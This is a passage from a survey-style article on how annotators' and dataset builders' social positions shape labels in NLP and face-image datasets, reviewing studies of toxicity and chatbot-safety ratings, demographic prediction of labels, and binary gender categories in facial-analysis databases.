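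Recruiting more Black annotators might therefore not be enough to prevent the misreadings of AAE behind the false alarms in the 2019 work, whereas telling annotators about the dialect did reduce the number of "offensive" labels. The null result is not conclusive, though, because the first study had only about 80 Black participants.

### Larger and more varied pools

Goyal and colleagues tested the remedy on a much larger scale. They had a contractor assemble three pools of American raters aged 18 to 35: people who identified as African American, people who identified as LGBTQ, and a control pool who identified as neither. Each pool gave five ratings to each of 25,500 comments from news sites. A third of the comments were chosen because they mentioned African Americans, and another third because they mentioned LGBTQ people.

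The overall differences were tiny. The table gives the odds that a control rater applied a label more strongly, divided by the same odds for a rater in each specialised pool. A ratio below 1 means control raters were less inclined to use the label.

| Label | Control vs LGBTQ pool | Control vs African American pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.957 | 0.986 (not significant) |
| Identity attack | 0.905 | 0.942 |
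| Insult | 0.930 | 1.066 |
| Profanity | 0.957 | 0.954 |
| Threat | 0.820 | 0.714 |

If an LGBTQ rater called 20% of comments toxic, a control rater would call about 19.3% toxic, given the odds ratio of 0.957. This difference is too small to notice in a single batch of labels, and it is statistically significant only because there were 382,500 annotations. The recruitment may also have made the pools more alike, because candidates had to get at least 75% of the screening questions right and the contractor showed them the explanation for each one they got wrong.

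But disagreements can cancel out in an average. For about 12% of comments, a specialised pool's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale, and the differences ran in both directions. One commenter sarcastically remarked that a man was "not brown enough" to be labelled a terrorist. All the control raters called this toxic, and none of the African American raters did. Another commenter observed that a news story had left out that the killer was black and the victims white. All the African American raters called this toxic, and none of the control raters did. The control raters seem to have reacted to the crude mention of skin colour in the first comment and missed the insinuation in the second.

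Of the comments with a large disagreement, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those with none. This suggests that the raters' backgrounds affected their ratings. Still, two groups of five raters from the same pool would also sometimes differ by a point, so identity can't account for the full 12%.

The researchers also trained a model on each pool's labels and measured how often it scored a toxic comment above a harmless one. On HateCheck, a set of test sentences written to expose weaknesses in hate-speech detectors, the model trained on the LGBTQ pool's labels did best, at 0.792, compared with 0.746 for the control pool's model and 0.709 for the African American pool's. On ordinary news comments, the order reversed. The ranking depended on the test set, whose labels came from other annotators.

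Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, asked whether the effects extended beyond abusive language. To build their dataset, POPQUORN, they recruited 1,484 annotators, sampled to match the American population in age, sex and race, and divided them among four tasks: rating offensiveness, rating politeness, rewriting emails to be more polite, and answering questions about a passage.

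On a five-point scale, Black annotators rated the same Reddit comments about 0.29 points more offensive than white annotators did. People aged 60 to 64 gave ratings 0.31 points higher than people aged 18 to 25. Men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly, although in the first study of *Annotators with Attitudes* women had rated anti-Black posts as more offensive than men had. The results may differ because the studies used different texts, since people can agree about rudeness in general and disagree about prejudice. Black annotators also rated emails as more polite than white annotators did, so they did not simply rate everything more harshly. Annotators with a college degree rated the emails as less polite than annotators who had only finished high school did.

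Annotators' backgrounds correlated with their performance even on questions that had right answers. Annotators with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those with high-school diplomas, and scores also differed by race and age. Pei and Jurgens connect these differences to unequal schooling and to reading experience. Such differences reflect skill or practice, so it would be a mistake to preserve them as valid alternative readings of a passage. In 8 of the 50 cases that the researchers checked by hand, however, crowd workers had found the correct answer and the answer key was wrong.

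The racial differences are less certain than they look. The statistical model adjusts for which comment was rated but not for who rated it, and each annotator rated 50 comments, so a few unusually strict people in a small group could produce what looks like a group effect. Pei and Jurgens also found that white annotators' average ratings correlated more closely with the comments' original scores (0.66) than Black or Asian annotators' averages did (about 0.4), and inferred that the original annotators had probably been white. But each comment had fewer than nine ratings, from a sample that mirrored the American population, so the average for Black or Asian annotators would often have come from one person. Such averages are noisier and would correlate less with the original scores, whatever the original annotators' race.

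More ratings per item make it easier to tell a lasting split between groups from an accident of who was on the panel. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 Americans to judge the safety of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something undesirable. Every rater judged every conversation, whereas most projects use three to five raters per item. After removing 19 people for careless work, the researchers had 104 ratings for each conversation, spread fairly evenly across racial groups.

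Aroyo and colleagues report that some demographic traits affected perceptions of safety more than others, but they don't give the size of each group's effect. Latino raters agreed with one another most by a standard reliability statistic, but white raters did by two other measures. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) models safety ratings by combinations of traits, but even with this much replication, its estimates for some smaller subgroups are too imprecise to be useful. For multiracial raters in a leftover category called "other", the interval runs from about −3.2 to 3.3, so even the direction of the effect is unclear.

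In the clearest result of the DICES paper, company specialists who write safety guidelines disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations. They called 30% unsafe that the crowd called safe, and the reverse happened for only 4%. In Waseem's comparison, the crowd flagged more than the experts did. Waseem's experts were activists, while those in DICES were staff who enforce a company's policy, so experts are not consistently stricter or more lenient than the crowd. Majority voting also contributes to the gap in DICES, because a conversation that 45 of 104 people consider unsafe is labelled safe.

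### Outsiders who see too little harm, and too much

In the invented example of Dina and Emre, the annotators outside the minority missed an insult. The examples from Goyal and colleagues suggest that outsiders do not, as a general rule, err towards "harmless" because they lack the experience to recognise harm. A larger study has since tested this for eight groups.

Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, started with 2,520 statements from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written remarks about minorities. The statements were about women or about Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican or Muslim people. To imitate a Reddit discussion, the researchers had the language model GPT-4o write comments to go before and after each statement, in two versions, one harmful and one benign. After discarding poor ones, they had 4,302 statements with context, which made 6,822 items together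 with the original statements.

The researchers recruited 828 people in the United States. Six people rated each post, three ingroup annotators, who belonged to the group the post was about, and three outgroup annotators, who did not. All six judged whether the post would be toxic to that group, using a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted scores above 3 as toxic. They recorded "missed harm" when the ingroup called a post toxic and the outgroup did not, and "amplified harm" when the outgroup called it toxic and the ingroup did not.

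Ingroup and outgroup annotators disagreed on 27.5% of the items. Across the whole dataset, outgroup annotators saw harm that ingroup annotators didn't see more often than they missed harm that ingroup annotators saw. They rated statements about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than ingroup annotators did, and they also overstated harm more often than they missed it in statements about Jewish people. The two errors were closer to balanced for statements about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people. Outgroup annotators rated statements about Asian people as less toxic than ingroup annotators did, and more often missed harm in them.

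Some of the 27.5% is chance, because two panels of three from the same group would not always agree either. But chance should produce both kinds of disagreement about equally, so it doesn't easily explain why one kind is more common for Asian people and the other for Black people.

Outgroup annotators make different errors for different groups. They overlook some abuse in statements about Asian people, but they flag some harmless conversations about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as toxic. Counting a comment as toxic whenever anybody flags it would catch more of the overlooked abuse, but it would also add to the false alarms, and moderators would then remove harmless conversations about people they meant to protect. No single adjustment for outgroup annotators can correct both errors, so a dataset builder has to find out whether the labels understate or overstate harm for each group.

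Nobody has established why outgroup ratings are too high for some groups and too low for others. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that Americans have become especially alert to prejudice against some groups and overestimate the harm. The wording of the question may also inflate outgroup ratings, since the outgroup had to guess how other people would react. In the 2019 experiment on dialect, workers were much more likely to say that a tweet could offend someone than that it offended them. But the wording can't explain why outgroup ratings were too low for Asian people. Outsiders may see some stereotypes about Asian people as compliments.

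Context brought the two sides closer together on statements about Asian and Black people but pushed them further apart on statements about the other six groups. Missed harm increased on average, though amplified harm remained more common. A language model wrote both the statements and the context, so annotators had no real speaker whose identity or intentions they could consider. Real posts by members of these groups, with reclaimed slurs and private jokes, might produce larger disagreements.

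The words "missed" and "amplified" also assume that the ingroup is right. This is reasonable when the question is what would hurt the group, although three members can't speak for all of it. It matters more when Suvarna and colleagues compare models. They trained the same language model on three versions of the labels and tested it on 669 items, using the ingroup's labels as the correct answers:

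| Labels used for training | Accuracy on the ingroup's labels |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.3% |
| Outgroup | 72.3% |
| Majority of both groups | 74.9% |
| Ingroup | 75.2% |

The ingroup's labels did best, as one would expect on a test that the ingroup had set. They beat the majority vote by about two items out of 669 and the outgroup's labels by about 19. The larger gap suggests that a builder who wants to predict the ingroup's judgments should include some of its members among the annotators. The comparison doesn't show how many to include or whether to keep their labels separate.

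Some dataset builders now use models for most of the labelling. For *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had GPT-4o label 125,000 Reddit comments for training and had native speakers label a test set of just under 3,000. The researchers examined apparent disagreements among the native speakers and found that many were defensible readings of the same comment. In a project like this, annotators' positions mainly affect the test set, and therefore which models are judged to be good.

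### Implicit bias and stated attitudes

Most of these researchers did not measure implicit bias, so their results do not show that it caused the differences in labels. Goyal, Pei, Aroyo, Suvarna and their colleagues recorded which groups annotators belonged to. A difference between groups could come from knowledge, conscious opinion or unconscious association, and the labels would look the same in each case.

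*Annotators with Attitudes* comes closer to measuring what annotators think, but Sap and colleagues measured only the attitudes that annotators reported. On their scale for racist beliefs, people agree or disagree with a series of statements. An annotator might agree with several without considering herself racist, but she still knows how she answered. Annotators also completed the scale after rating the posts, so having just called an anti-Black post harmless could have influenced their answers.

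The 2019 experiment on dialect is more suggestive, because workers changed their labels after a reminder about the tweet's author. The reminder may have helped them correct for an automatic association between AAE and rudeness. But they may instead have learned that a phrase means something different in the dialect, or wanted to avoid looking prejudiced, an explanation that Sap and colleagues raise. Workers who saw the dialect label lowered their ratings of whether a tweet would offend anyone, but not significantly their ratings of how offensive they found it themselves. That looks more like new information than a corrected attitude. Workers who had to think about race lowered both ratings.

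In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) asked inexperienced annotators how warm and how competent they considered various social groups, which was again a measure of stated views. The answers were related to how the annotators labelled hate speech. For a large existing dataset and a classifier, the researchers measured stereotypes by which words tend to occur near each group's name, and linked these to the combined labels and to the classifier's systematic errors. Associations in a culture's writing may well reflect what its members think without noticing, but they don't show what any particular annotator had in mind.

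Implicit bias can also appear in tasks that don't mention prejudice, such as describing photographs. In *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (2016), Emiel van Miltenburg examined captions that crowd workers had written for a widely used collection of pictures. The workers were supposed to describe only what they could see, but some guessed at people's jobs and relationships, for example by describing a conversation between a man and a woman as a boss criticising an employee. The workers also tended to mention ethnicity when the person was not white and to leave it out otherwise.

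Few of these workers probably meant to stereotype anyone, so implicit bias is a plausible explanation. But the captions are the only evidence for it, because Van Miltenburg did not test the workers separately. Inferring a bias from a caption does not confirm that the bias produced the caption. Some workers may have mentioned ethnicity deliberately, because they thought a useful description should include whatever readers would not assume.

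A direct test would measure annotators' stated attitudes and implicit associations separately. Researchers could record the stated attitudes and give annotators the Implicit Association Test, a common psychological test that times how quickly people sort words or faces into paired categories. They could then check whether the implicit scores predict labels that the stated attitudes don't. None of the studies described here did this. The distinction matters to dataset builders because a questionnaire can pick up opinions that annotators are willing to state, and better instructions can supply knowledge they lack, but neither reliably reveals associations that annotators don't know they have.

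## How much of the disagreement social identity explains

Researchers usually record an annotator's position as a few details from a recruitment form, such as age, gender, race and education. But positionality also covers experience, and a form captures little of that. Researchers can test whether demographic details are a good measure of positionality by checking how well they predict individual annotators' labels. Comparing group averages isn't enough, because two averages can differ even when most members of both groups give much the same range of labels.

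The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring an individual's view from a group average. The sociologist W. S. Robinson warned of it in 1950, and *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski et al., 2023) applies the warning to annotators. Even if white annotators are more likely on average to label African American English as toxic, a particular white annotator may not be.

### An invented example: 2.4 against 2.9

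Suppose two groups of equal size rate the same comment for toxicity on a five-point scale. All the numbers here are made up. One group's average is 2.4 and the other's is 2.9. The standard deviation within each group is 1.2, so roughly two thirds of the members are within 1.2 points of their group's average.

With 500 raters per group, the gap between the averages has a standard error of 1.2 × √(2/500), or about 0.08 points. The observed gap of 0.5 is more than six times that, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

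Yet group membership explains very little of the variation in ratings. The overall average is 2.65, and each group's average is 0.25 away from it, so the variance between the groups is 0.25², or 0.0625. The variance within each group is 1.2², or 1.44. Membership accounts for about 4% of the total variance (0.0625 of 1.5025), and the other 96% is disagreement between people in the same group. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random member of the higher group gives a higher rating than a random member of the lower one only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were identical.

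Now suppose the dataset builder calls a comment toxic when its average rating is above 2.65. The lower group's ratings make this comment "not toxic" and the higher group's make it "toxic", although about 42% of each group are on the other group's side of the cutoff. So the choice of group can decide the label even when knowing a person's group does little to predict their rating. The difference between the groups will sound large if a researcher reports only its statistical significance, and unimportant if they report only the 4%.

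### The share of variation in real datasets

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, did a similar calculation for ten sets of real annotations. They used regression to separate the influence of the text from that of the annotators' recorded characteristics. Those characteristics explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the total variation in ratings. The same kind of information explained 72% of the variation in Americans' votes in the 2012 presidential election.

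These percentages somewhat understate the influence of annotators' characteristics on disagreement, because the total variation includes differences between texts. For example, almost everyone rates a death threat as worse than a recipe, which adds to the variation even though the annotators agree. The right-hand column below excludes the variation between texts from Hu and Collier's totals.

| What annotators rated | Information about the annotators | Share of all variation | Share of variation within texts |
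|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness of emails (POPQUORN) | Demographics | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments (POPQUORN) | Demographics | 2.9% | 4.1% |
| Toxicity of tweets (*Annotators with Attitudes*) | Demographics and attitudes | 4.5% | 10.4% |
| Toxicity of social-media comments | Demographics, attitudes and behaviour | 10.6% | 14.0% |
| Acceptability of everyday behaviour | Demographics | 9.7% | 14.6% |

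Even on this more generous measure, most of the disagreement remains unexplained. Some of it probably reflects positionality, through experiences that nobody asked the annotators about, but some must also be noise from vague questions, passing moods and misclicks.

The regression also assumes that a characteristic shifts ratings by the same amount for every text. If women rated sexist comments higher than men did but other insults lower, the two effects would partly cancel out, and gender would seem to matter less than it does. The figures therefore describe the average influence of annotators' backgrounds, and the influence on ratings of particular comments could be much stronger.

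### Gender in four ordinary tasks

*Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks* (Biester, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) compared men's and women's labels on four language tasks that had no direct connection to gender. Annotators had rated the emotions in news headlines, the similarity of word pairs, and the sentiment of posts, most of which contained "young" or "old", and had judged whether a speaker was committed to a statement.

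To test whether a difference could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the gender labels among the annotators up to 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled groups differed by more than the real ones. Only the sentiment task produced a significant difference. Men more often chose "somewhat positive" or "somewhat negative", while women more often chose "neutral" or one of the extremes. Neither women nor men agreed significantly more with their own gender than with the other on any task.

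The result for word similarity surprised the researchers, because some of the word pairs reflected known differences between men's and women's associations. The headlines are weaker evidence because only three men and three women rated them. Six people can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. Biester and colleagues also chose these tasks largely because the data existed. They wrote to the creators of 23 other datasets, and most of the 16 who replied had not collected or considered collecting annotators' demographics.

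The researchers suggest that earlier studies found larger differences because they used hate speech and other material that concerns people's identities. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, similarly reports that group identity influences labels particularly in socially charged tasks, but does not consistently explain differences in tasks such as judging word similarity.

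### Predicting an annotator's next label

If demographic categories measured position well, they should help a model predict how a particular person will label something. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested this on toxicity labels from 5,002 annotators. Their basic model had a separate component for each annotator, trained on that person's own labels. They then added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they built a version with people assigned to groups at random.

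The models with real groups did no better than those with random groups. On a scale from 0 to 100, the basic model and the version with gender groups both scored 62.2 on women's labels, while the version with random groups scored 62.4. The differences were not significant for any attribute.

This is a demanding test, because the model was already trained on about 17 labels from each annotator. An annotator's gender may not improve predictions once the model has been trained on her labels, but may still be useful when the model has no other information about her. The toxicity dataset also covered all kinds of abuse, and the researchers expected group information to help more with comments about the groups themselves.

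Two years later, in *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model predicts the labels of annotators who were not in its training data. They combined five datasets, with 147,297 labels from 2,614 people in the United States, covering ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. They trained the language model Llama 3 to predict each person's labels from the text alone, or from the text plus the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, or both.

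When the model had been trained on other labels by the same annotators, the four attributes improved its predictions a little, and the identification number improved them much more. Using the attributes together with the identification number made no substantial difference compared with using the number alone. For annotators whose labels were not in the training data, the attributes gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

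The researchers then found that nearly all the improvement came from annotators whose combination of attributes was unique in the dataset. There was no consistent gain for annotators who shared a combination with others. The model had used the attributes to identify individuals. It had learned, for example, how one 62-year-old Asian man with a graduate degree labels, but little about how older people, Asian people, men or graduates label in general.

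A newer, stronger model than Llama 3 might find patterns that it missed. But no model can recover information that the four attributes don't contain, and Hu and Collier found only weak relationships with ordinary regression. Giving a model more attributes isn't a reliable remedy, because *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports that doing so can make the model agree with people less.

An annotator's past ratings generally predict their new ratings better than demographics do. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, trained a model on half of the raters in each of several datasets and tested it on the other half. For each new rater, the model received some of their earlier ratings, their demographics, or a "value profile", a short description of their values that another model wrote from those ratings. Value profiles generally ranked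 between earlier ratings and demographics. Demographics beat the profiles only on an American opinion survey, where political affiliation predicted many of the answers.

Past ratings had an advantage because they came from the same task the model had to predict. But the researchers also used the profiles to sort raters into groups. On the DICES chatbot conversations, two groups kept about 60% of the useful information in the raters' earlier ratings, and this worked better than the best demographic grouping of similar size. The raters seem to have had a few common outlooks that didn't match their demographic categories.

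### Strict raters and particular comments

The racial differences that Pei and Jurgens found in POPQUORN could have come from a few strict raters, because their analysis didn't adjust for who gave each rating. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) made that adjustment in *Who and What?*, where they reanalysed the offensiveness ratings from POPQUORN and three other datasets of harmful language, a total of more than 205,000 ratings from over 8,000 annotators. Their models considered up to 19 annotator characteristics, more than 300 text features, and combinations of these. The models shrank small or uncertain effects towards zero, and the researchers kept those that remained clearly different from zero.

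In POPQUORN, no annotator characteristic had a detectable effect by itself after adjustment for individual strictness, and the researchers suggest that this adjustment may explain why their result differs from Pei and Jurgens's. However, the more hateful words a comment contained, the higher older annotators rated it, while the number of such words made little difference to younger annotators. In a dataset of hate speech, the effect of age depended on ideology. Older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals, but older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, so an analysis of age alone would average these opposite effects and find little.

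For another dataset, D3CODE, the researchers randomly split annotators who had rated the same comments into two groups. About half of the surviving effects appeared in both groups, including the effect of "care", a moral attitude that measures how important someone thinks it is to protect vulnerable people from harm. The other effects appeared in only one group, even though the groups had similar demographics, so matching one panel's demographics may not be enough to reproduce its patterns in another.

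The last dataset was large enough to divide into subsets with different comments and annotators. Only two annotator characteristics affected toxicity ratings in all three subsets the researchers analysed, and both were attitudes to the specific comment. Annotators rated a comment as less toxic when they were fine with seeing it and more toxic when they thought the site should remove it.

These attitudes survived partly because they are close to the rating itself. Someone who wants a comment removed will usually call it toxic, so wanting it removed does little to explain the rating. The result is better evidence that broad categories leave out important factors than it is of what causes the disagreement.

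Maurer and colleagues call their approach conservative and had to use smaller subsets of the largest dataset, so they may have missed some real effects. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) also adjusts for individual raters and items, and reports that demographics and cultural background still helped to predict safety ratings. Dataset builders shouldn't assume that group effects are zero. The effects probably depend heavily on the dataset, particularly on whether its annotators come from one country or many.

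### Disagreement inside a community

If group membership determined how people read a comment, members of a group should agree with one another about words aimed at them. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied reclaimed slurs, which some members of the targeted group use among themselves to express pride or affection. The researchers chose one slur each against gay people, Black people and women, and asked members of those communities to label 100 online posts per slur. They received 21 completed sets of labels.

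Agreement was low on every question. The researchers measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. A score of 0.80 is conventionally considered high. The average was 0.21 for the sexist slur, 0.15 for the anti-gay slur and 0.06 for the anti-Black slur, and no question scored above 0.33 for any slur. Scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.20 on whether a moderation system should report a post as hate speech if a member of the community had written it.

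The researchers also interviewed seven of the annotators. One, who is trans, didn't use the anti-gay slur because they saw it as a word reclaimed mainly by cisgender gay men. On a recruitment form, this annotator would count as an insider because they belong to the LGBTQIA+ community, but they considered themselves an outsider for this word. Another, who had labelled the posts containing the anti-Black slur, grew up in Nigeria, where other slurs, such as the anti-gay one, were more common.

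Much of the disagreement may have had simpler causes. The posts came without their writers' names or the conversations around them. Two annotators read one tweet differently because one recognised an allusion to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. Some posts used the anti-gay slur in its British sense of "cigarette". The annotators received no training, and several found the categories of reclamation hard to tell apart. The annotators were also recruited through organisations for people who work in AI, so they don't represent their communities. However, people with similar careers might be expected to agree more.

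The study had no outsiders for comparison, so it can't show whether insiders agree with each other more than outsiders do. But the low agreement scores are a problem for datasets such as ModelCitizens that treat the judgment of three ingroup annotators as the correct answer, because a different three could easily reach a different verdict.

### Differing values, unclear rules and mistakes

Annotators can disagree because they have different values, because the instructions are unclear, or because they misunderstand the task. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tries to tell these causes apart without asking annotators to explain themselves, since people often can't report accurately how they reach a decision.

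The researchers used the DICES ratings of chatbot conversations. A language model first identified features of each conversation, such as a user asking for advice or the chatbot changing the subject. For each annotator, the researchers then fitted a set of simple rules that predicted which conversations that person would call unsafe. Comparing these with rules fitted to safety experts' labels showed where an annotator had applied a different standard.

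Some annotators misunderstood the task, which was to judge only the chatbot's reply. They marked conversations as unsafe because the user said something harmful, even when the chatbot replied safely. Clearer instructions, rather than a more varied panel, would fix this.

Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The experts had called such replies safe, but the instructions were unclear about whether they were good enough. The same was true of friendly follow-up questions about harmful topics. A builder could settle both points by adding a sentence to the instructions, but would have to decide how firmly a chatbot should object, and people's values affect that decision. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that unclear rules and differing values often overlap in this way.

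They also fitted rules to the majority label within each demographic group. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot talked warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this reply unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. The difference may reflect how seriously people take misinformation, but the method shows what annotators disagree about, not why. The researchers say nobody should use their group findings to predict an individual's decisions.

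Some of the differences Oesterling and colleagues found may come from raters who were not paying attention. They describe using all 123 raters, although the DICES team had removed 19 of them for careless work.

Missing answers can also look like disagreement. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes an annotator who named a main emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items. Reading the blanks as "no emotion" would make this annotator seem to disagree with the others very often. The paper recommends recording "no emotion", "can't tell" and no answer separately.

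### Quotas, published labels and predictions

Recruiting by quota is most justified when the items concern a particular group and the builder wants to know how its members react on average. As the invented example shows, a modest difference in averages can reverse a label. But quotas have to be large to detect such a difference on a single item. With five people from each group in that example, the group with the lower true average would have the higher sample average about a quarter of the time. Getting the order right 95% of the time would take about 32 people from each group.

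Few projects can afford that for every comment. Maurer and colleagues suggest spending selectively, for instance by having many women from different backgrounds label comments with slurs against women. A quota of one or two people per group mostly adds individual opinions, which the builder shouldn't present as the group's view. For some tasks, it may be better to recruit by relevant experience, such as having been the target of online abuse, than by demographic category.

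Publishing individual labels is useful however much identity turns out to matter, because most of the disagreement is between individuals and an average hides it. Each annotator should have a code in the published file, so that researchers can see which labels came from the same person. Without these codes, they can't distinguish the effect of a strict annotator from a difference between groups.

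Adding demographics to those codes creates a privacy risk. In *Beyond Demographics*, age, gender, race and education were enough to single out some annotators, and anyone who knew those facts about a colleague could look up her ratings of dozens of comments. Biester and colleagues want dataset builders to collect demographics and release individual labels as far as annotators' privacy allows. A builder could publish the labels with codes and broad demographic categories, and give the details only to researchers who agree to protect them.

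Predicting one annotator's view from demographics is hard to justify for most labelling tasks. In the invented example, guessing from group membership which side of the cut-off a person was on would be right 58% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Political questions can be an exception when the form records party affiliation. Asking a model to play "a Black woman aged 40" instead of recruiting annotators is especially risky, because the answer may be a stereotype and no real annotator is there to contradict it. Having a particular person label a batch of comments is a better way to learn how she judges them.

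## How dataset builders' positions shape categories, instructions and collection

Researchers who compare annotators usually give all of them the same question. If the form offers only "male" and "female", annotators can't record any other answer, however varied their backgrounds. The form's designer made that decision, and recruiting more annotators won't change it. Gender in photographs of faces is a useful category to follow from beginning to end of dataset building, because builders label it often and seldom explain how.

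### Gender in face images, from the task to the label

Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020), in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, collected 277 papers on facial analysis from 2014 to 2019 and read the documentation of 92 databases mentioned in them that contained images of people. In 33 of the databases, every image had a gender label, and 15 of these also included race labels. Another 25 gave only summary figures, such as the percentage of women, and 34 gave no information about gender or race.

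Dataset builders first decide whether the task needs gender labels. A face-recognition system can match a photograph to a person without using their gender, so builders of recognition databases often left the label out. Builders who want a model to classify faces by gender need a label on every image, so they have to decide which gender categories to use.

A dataset's purpose also affects how its builders describe the people in the images. One database was meant for recognising people across gender transition, so its builders treated changes in appearance as a difficulty for the software. They defined a transgender person as someone who undergoes hormone replacement therapy, which excludes trans people who don't take hormones. This definition suits a test of how hormones affect face recognition, but it would not suit a database meant to represent trans people.

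Builders may decide to leave gender out of a dataset, but other people can add it later. *Labelled Faces in the Wild*, a well-known face recognition database, originally had no gender labels, and one group of researchers later added them.

The builders of all but one database offered just two gender categories, which they wrote as "male" and "female", "man" and "woman", or "M" and "W". The exception was a database of facial expressions whose builders listed 5% of the faces as "unsure", which still implies that each face belongs to one of two groups. The builders of PubFig, a database of public figures, had labels for "male" and "attractive woman" but none for "female" or "attractive man". That combination has no obvious technical reason and seems to reflect a view of which facts about women are worth recording.

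Race categories varied much more than gender categories. One database divided people into "Caucasian" and "Moroccan", and PubFig used "White", "Asian", "Black" and "Indian". Anyone who compares these lists can see that the builders chose the categories. The choice is harder to notice in the gender labels, because nearly all the builders made the same one. Harding similarly argues that repeating an experiment can't reveal an assumption that everyone shares.

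Builders described their labelling process for only 4 of the 33 databases with gender labels, and they gave a source for the categories in only 2 of those 4. For the other 29, a reader can't find out whether annotators were told to judge gender by hair, clothing, bone structure or general impression, or whether they received any instructions at all. Builders described the process for 6 of the 15 databases with race labels, so they seem to have thought that race needed more explanation than gender.

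One of the two databases with a source was the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru made to test commercial software that guesses gender from faces. They said they used "male" and "female" because the systems they were testing did. This is a sensible reason for an audit, since nobody can score a system's answers against categories it never gives, but it shows how a convention survives among people who know its limits. Buolamwini and Gebru described the two categories as a limitation of their work and had to use them anyway, so their beliefs about gender explain very little about the labels, though earlier builders' beliefs may explain more.

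### How the label gets onto the image

PubFig's builders sent each labelling job to three crowd workers and kept a label only if all three agreed. They collected more than 125,000 labels this way over about a month. The rule removes careless mistakes, but it also removes many of the faces people disagree about.

Suppose a proportion *p* of workers would call a certain face male and the rest would not. If the three workers answer independently, they all agree with probability *p*³ + (1 − *p*)³. For a face that 98% of workers would call male, this is about 94%, so the builder almost always keeps it. For a face that divides workers evenly, it is only 25%. (These figures are invented, and the formula applies to any yes-or-no question.)

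A dataset filtered like this will make gender look easier to see than it is. If a face that evenly divides the workers stays in the dataset, its label will look as certain as all the others, though it is as likely to be "male" as not. The builder's rule treats every discarded face as bad data. Some of these faces will be blurred or badly lit, but others will belong to people whose appearance doesn't match the workers' expectations of men and women.

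For the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, three annotators, including the researchers, labelled politicians' gender using their names, titles and photographs. A title such as "Ms" can reflect how a politician describes herself, but a label based on a photograph records how she looks to a stranger. The two methods will usually give the same answer, but a user who sees only the label "female" can't tell which was used.

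IBM's Diversity in Faces, the other database with a source for its categories, came with both automatic estimates and labels from crowd workers. Its builders also called a binary gender system a limitation, and tried to soften it by giving each face a score between 0 and 1. But the crowd workers still had to choose between male and female, so a score in the middle shows doubt about which of the two a person is and can't show that the person is neither.

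The problem with using only two gender labels is hard to detect from overall accuracy, because most people in most databases would probably accept the label they received. If 1% of the people in a test set described themselves as neither men nor women, a model limited to those two labels could still be right about the other 99%. Scheuerman and colleagues cite an earlier test in which gender classifiers consistently did worse on trans people than on other people, a difference that a builder could find only by comparing results for the two groups.

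*In the Walled Garden* (Scheuerman, 2024) reports that Google, followed by other companies, began removing gender labels from its vision models after academics criticised them for excluding trans and non-binary people. A better-trained or more diverse group of annotators could not have made that change, because it required the companies to decide whether to label gender at all.

Builders can also avoid naming categories. Sony AI's *New Dataset Labeling Breakthrough Strips Social Constructs in Image Recognition* describes a dataset for which annotators looked at three faces and picked the one least like the other two. Annotators did not have to assign a person of mixed ethnicity or a gender non-conforming person to a single category. But they still decided which features made two faces alike, so this method may reduce the influence of the builders' categories and increase that of the annotators'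 habits.

### Choosing people and pictures

Builders' judgments also affect which faces enter a database. The builders of FER-2013, a database of facial expressions, searched Google with keywords, some of them related to gender, age or ethnicity, but did not explain how they chose the keywords. Builders can collect only the pictures their keywords return, so if they think of only four ethnicities, the search will probably find few people from a fifth.

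The builders of another database recruited 230 people from the area around a university and reported that "most ethnicities and races were included". They named four groups, Caucasian, Asian, African American and Hispanic, so their idea of "most" evidently came from the categories familiar to them. Microsoft's builders said that the scale of their celebrity dataset guaranteed its diversity of gender, age, profession, race and nationality. But a large collection of celebrities can still leave out many kinds of people, because it includes only famous people.

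Dataset builders sometimes settle the labels themselves. MORPH, a database of photographs from public records, contained 33 people whose recorded race varied between photographs. Its builders sometimes used the race that appeared most often, and sometimes looked at the photographs and chose a race if the team widely agreed. For others, including some people of mixed race, they wrote "Other". Agreement within the team is a weak check, because colleagues who grew up with the same racial categories may easily agree on a label that the person in the photograph would not choose.

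These builders at least described what they did. They chose the categories and also decided the difficult cases, which shows that dataset builders can also act as annotators.

### What builders consider worth reporting

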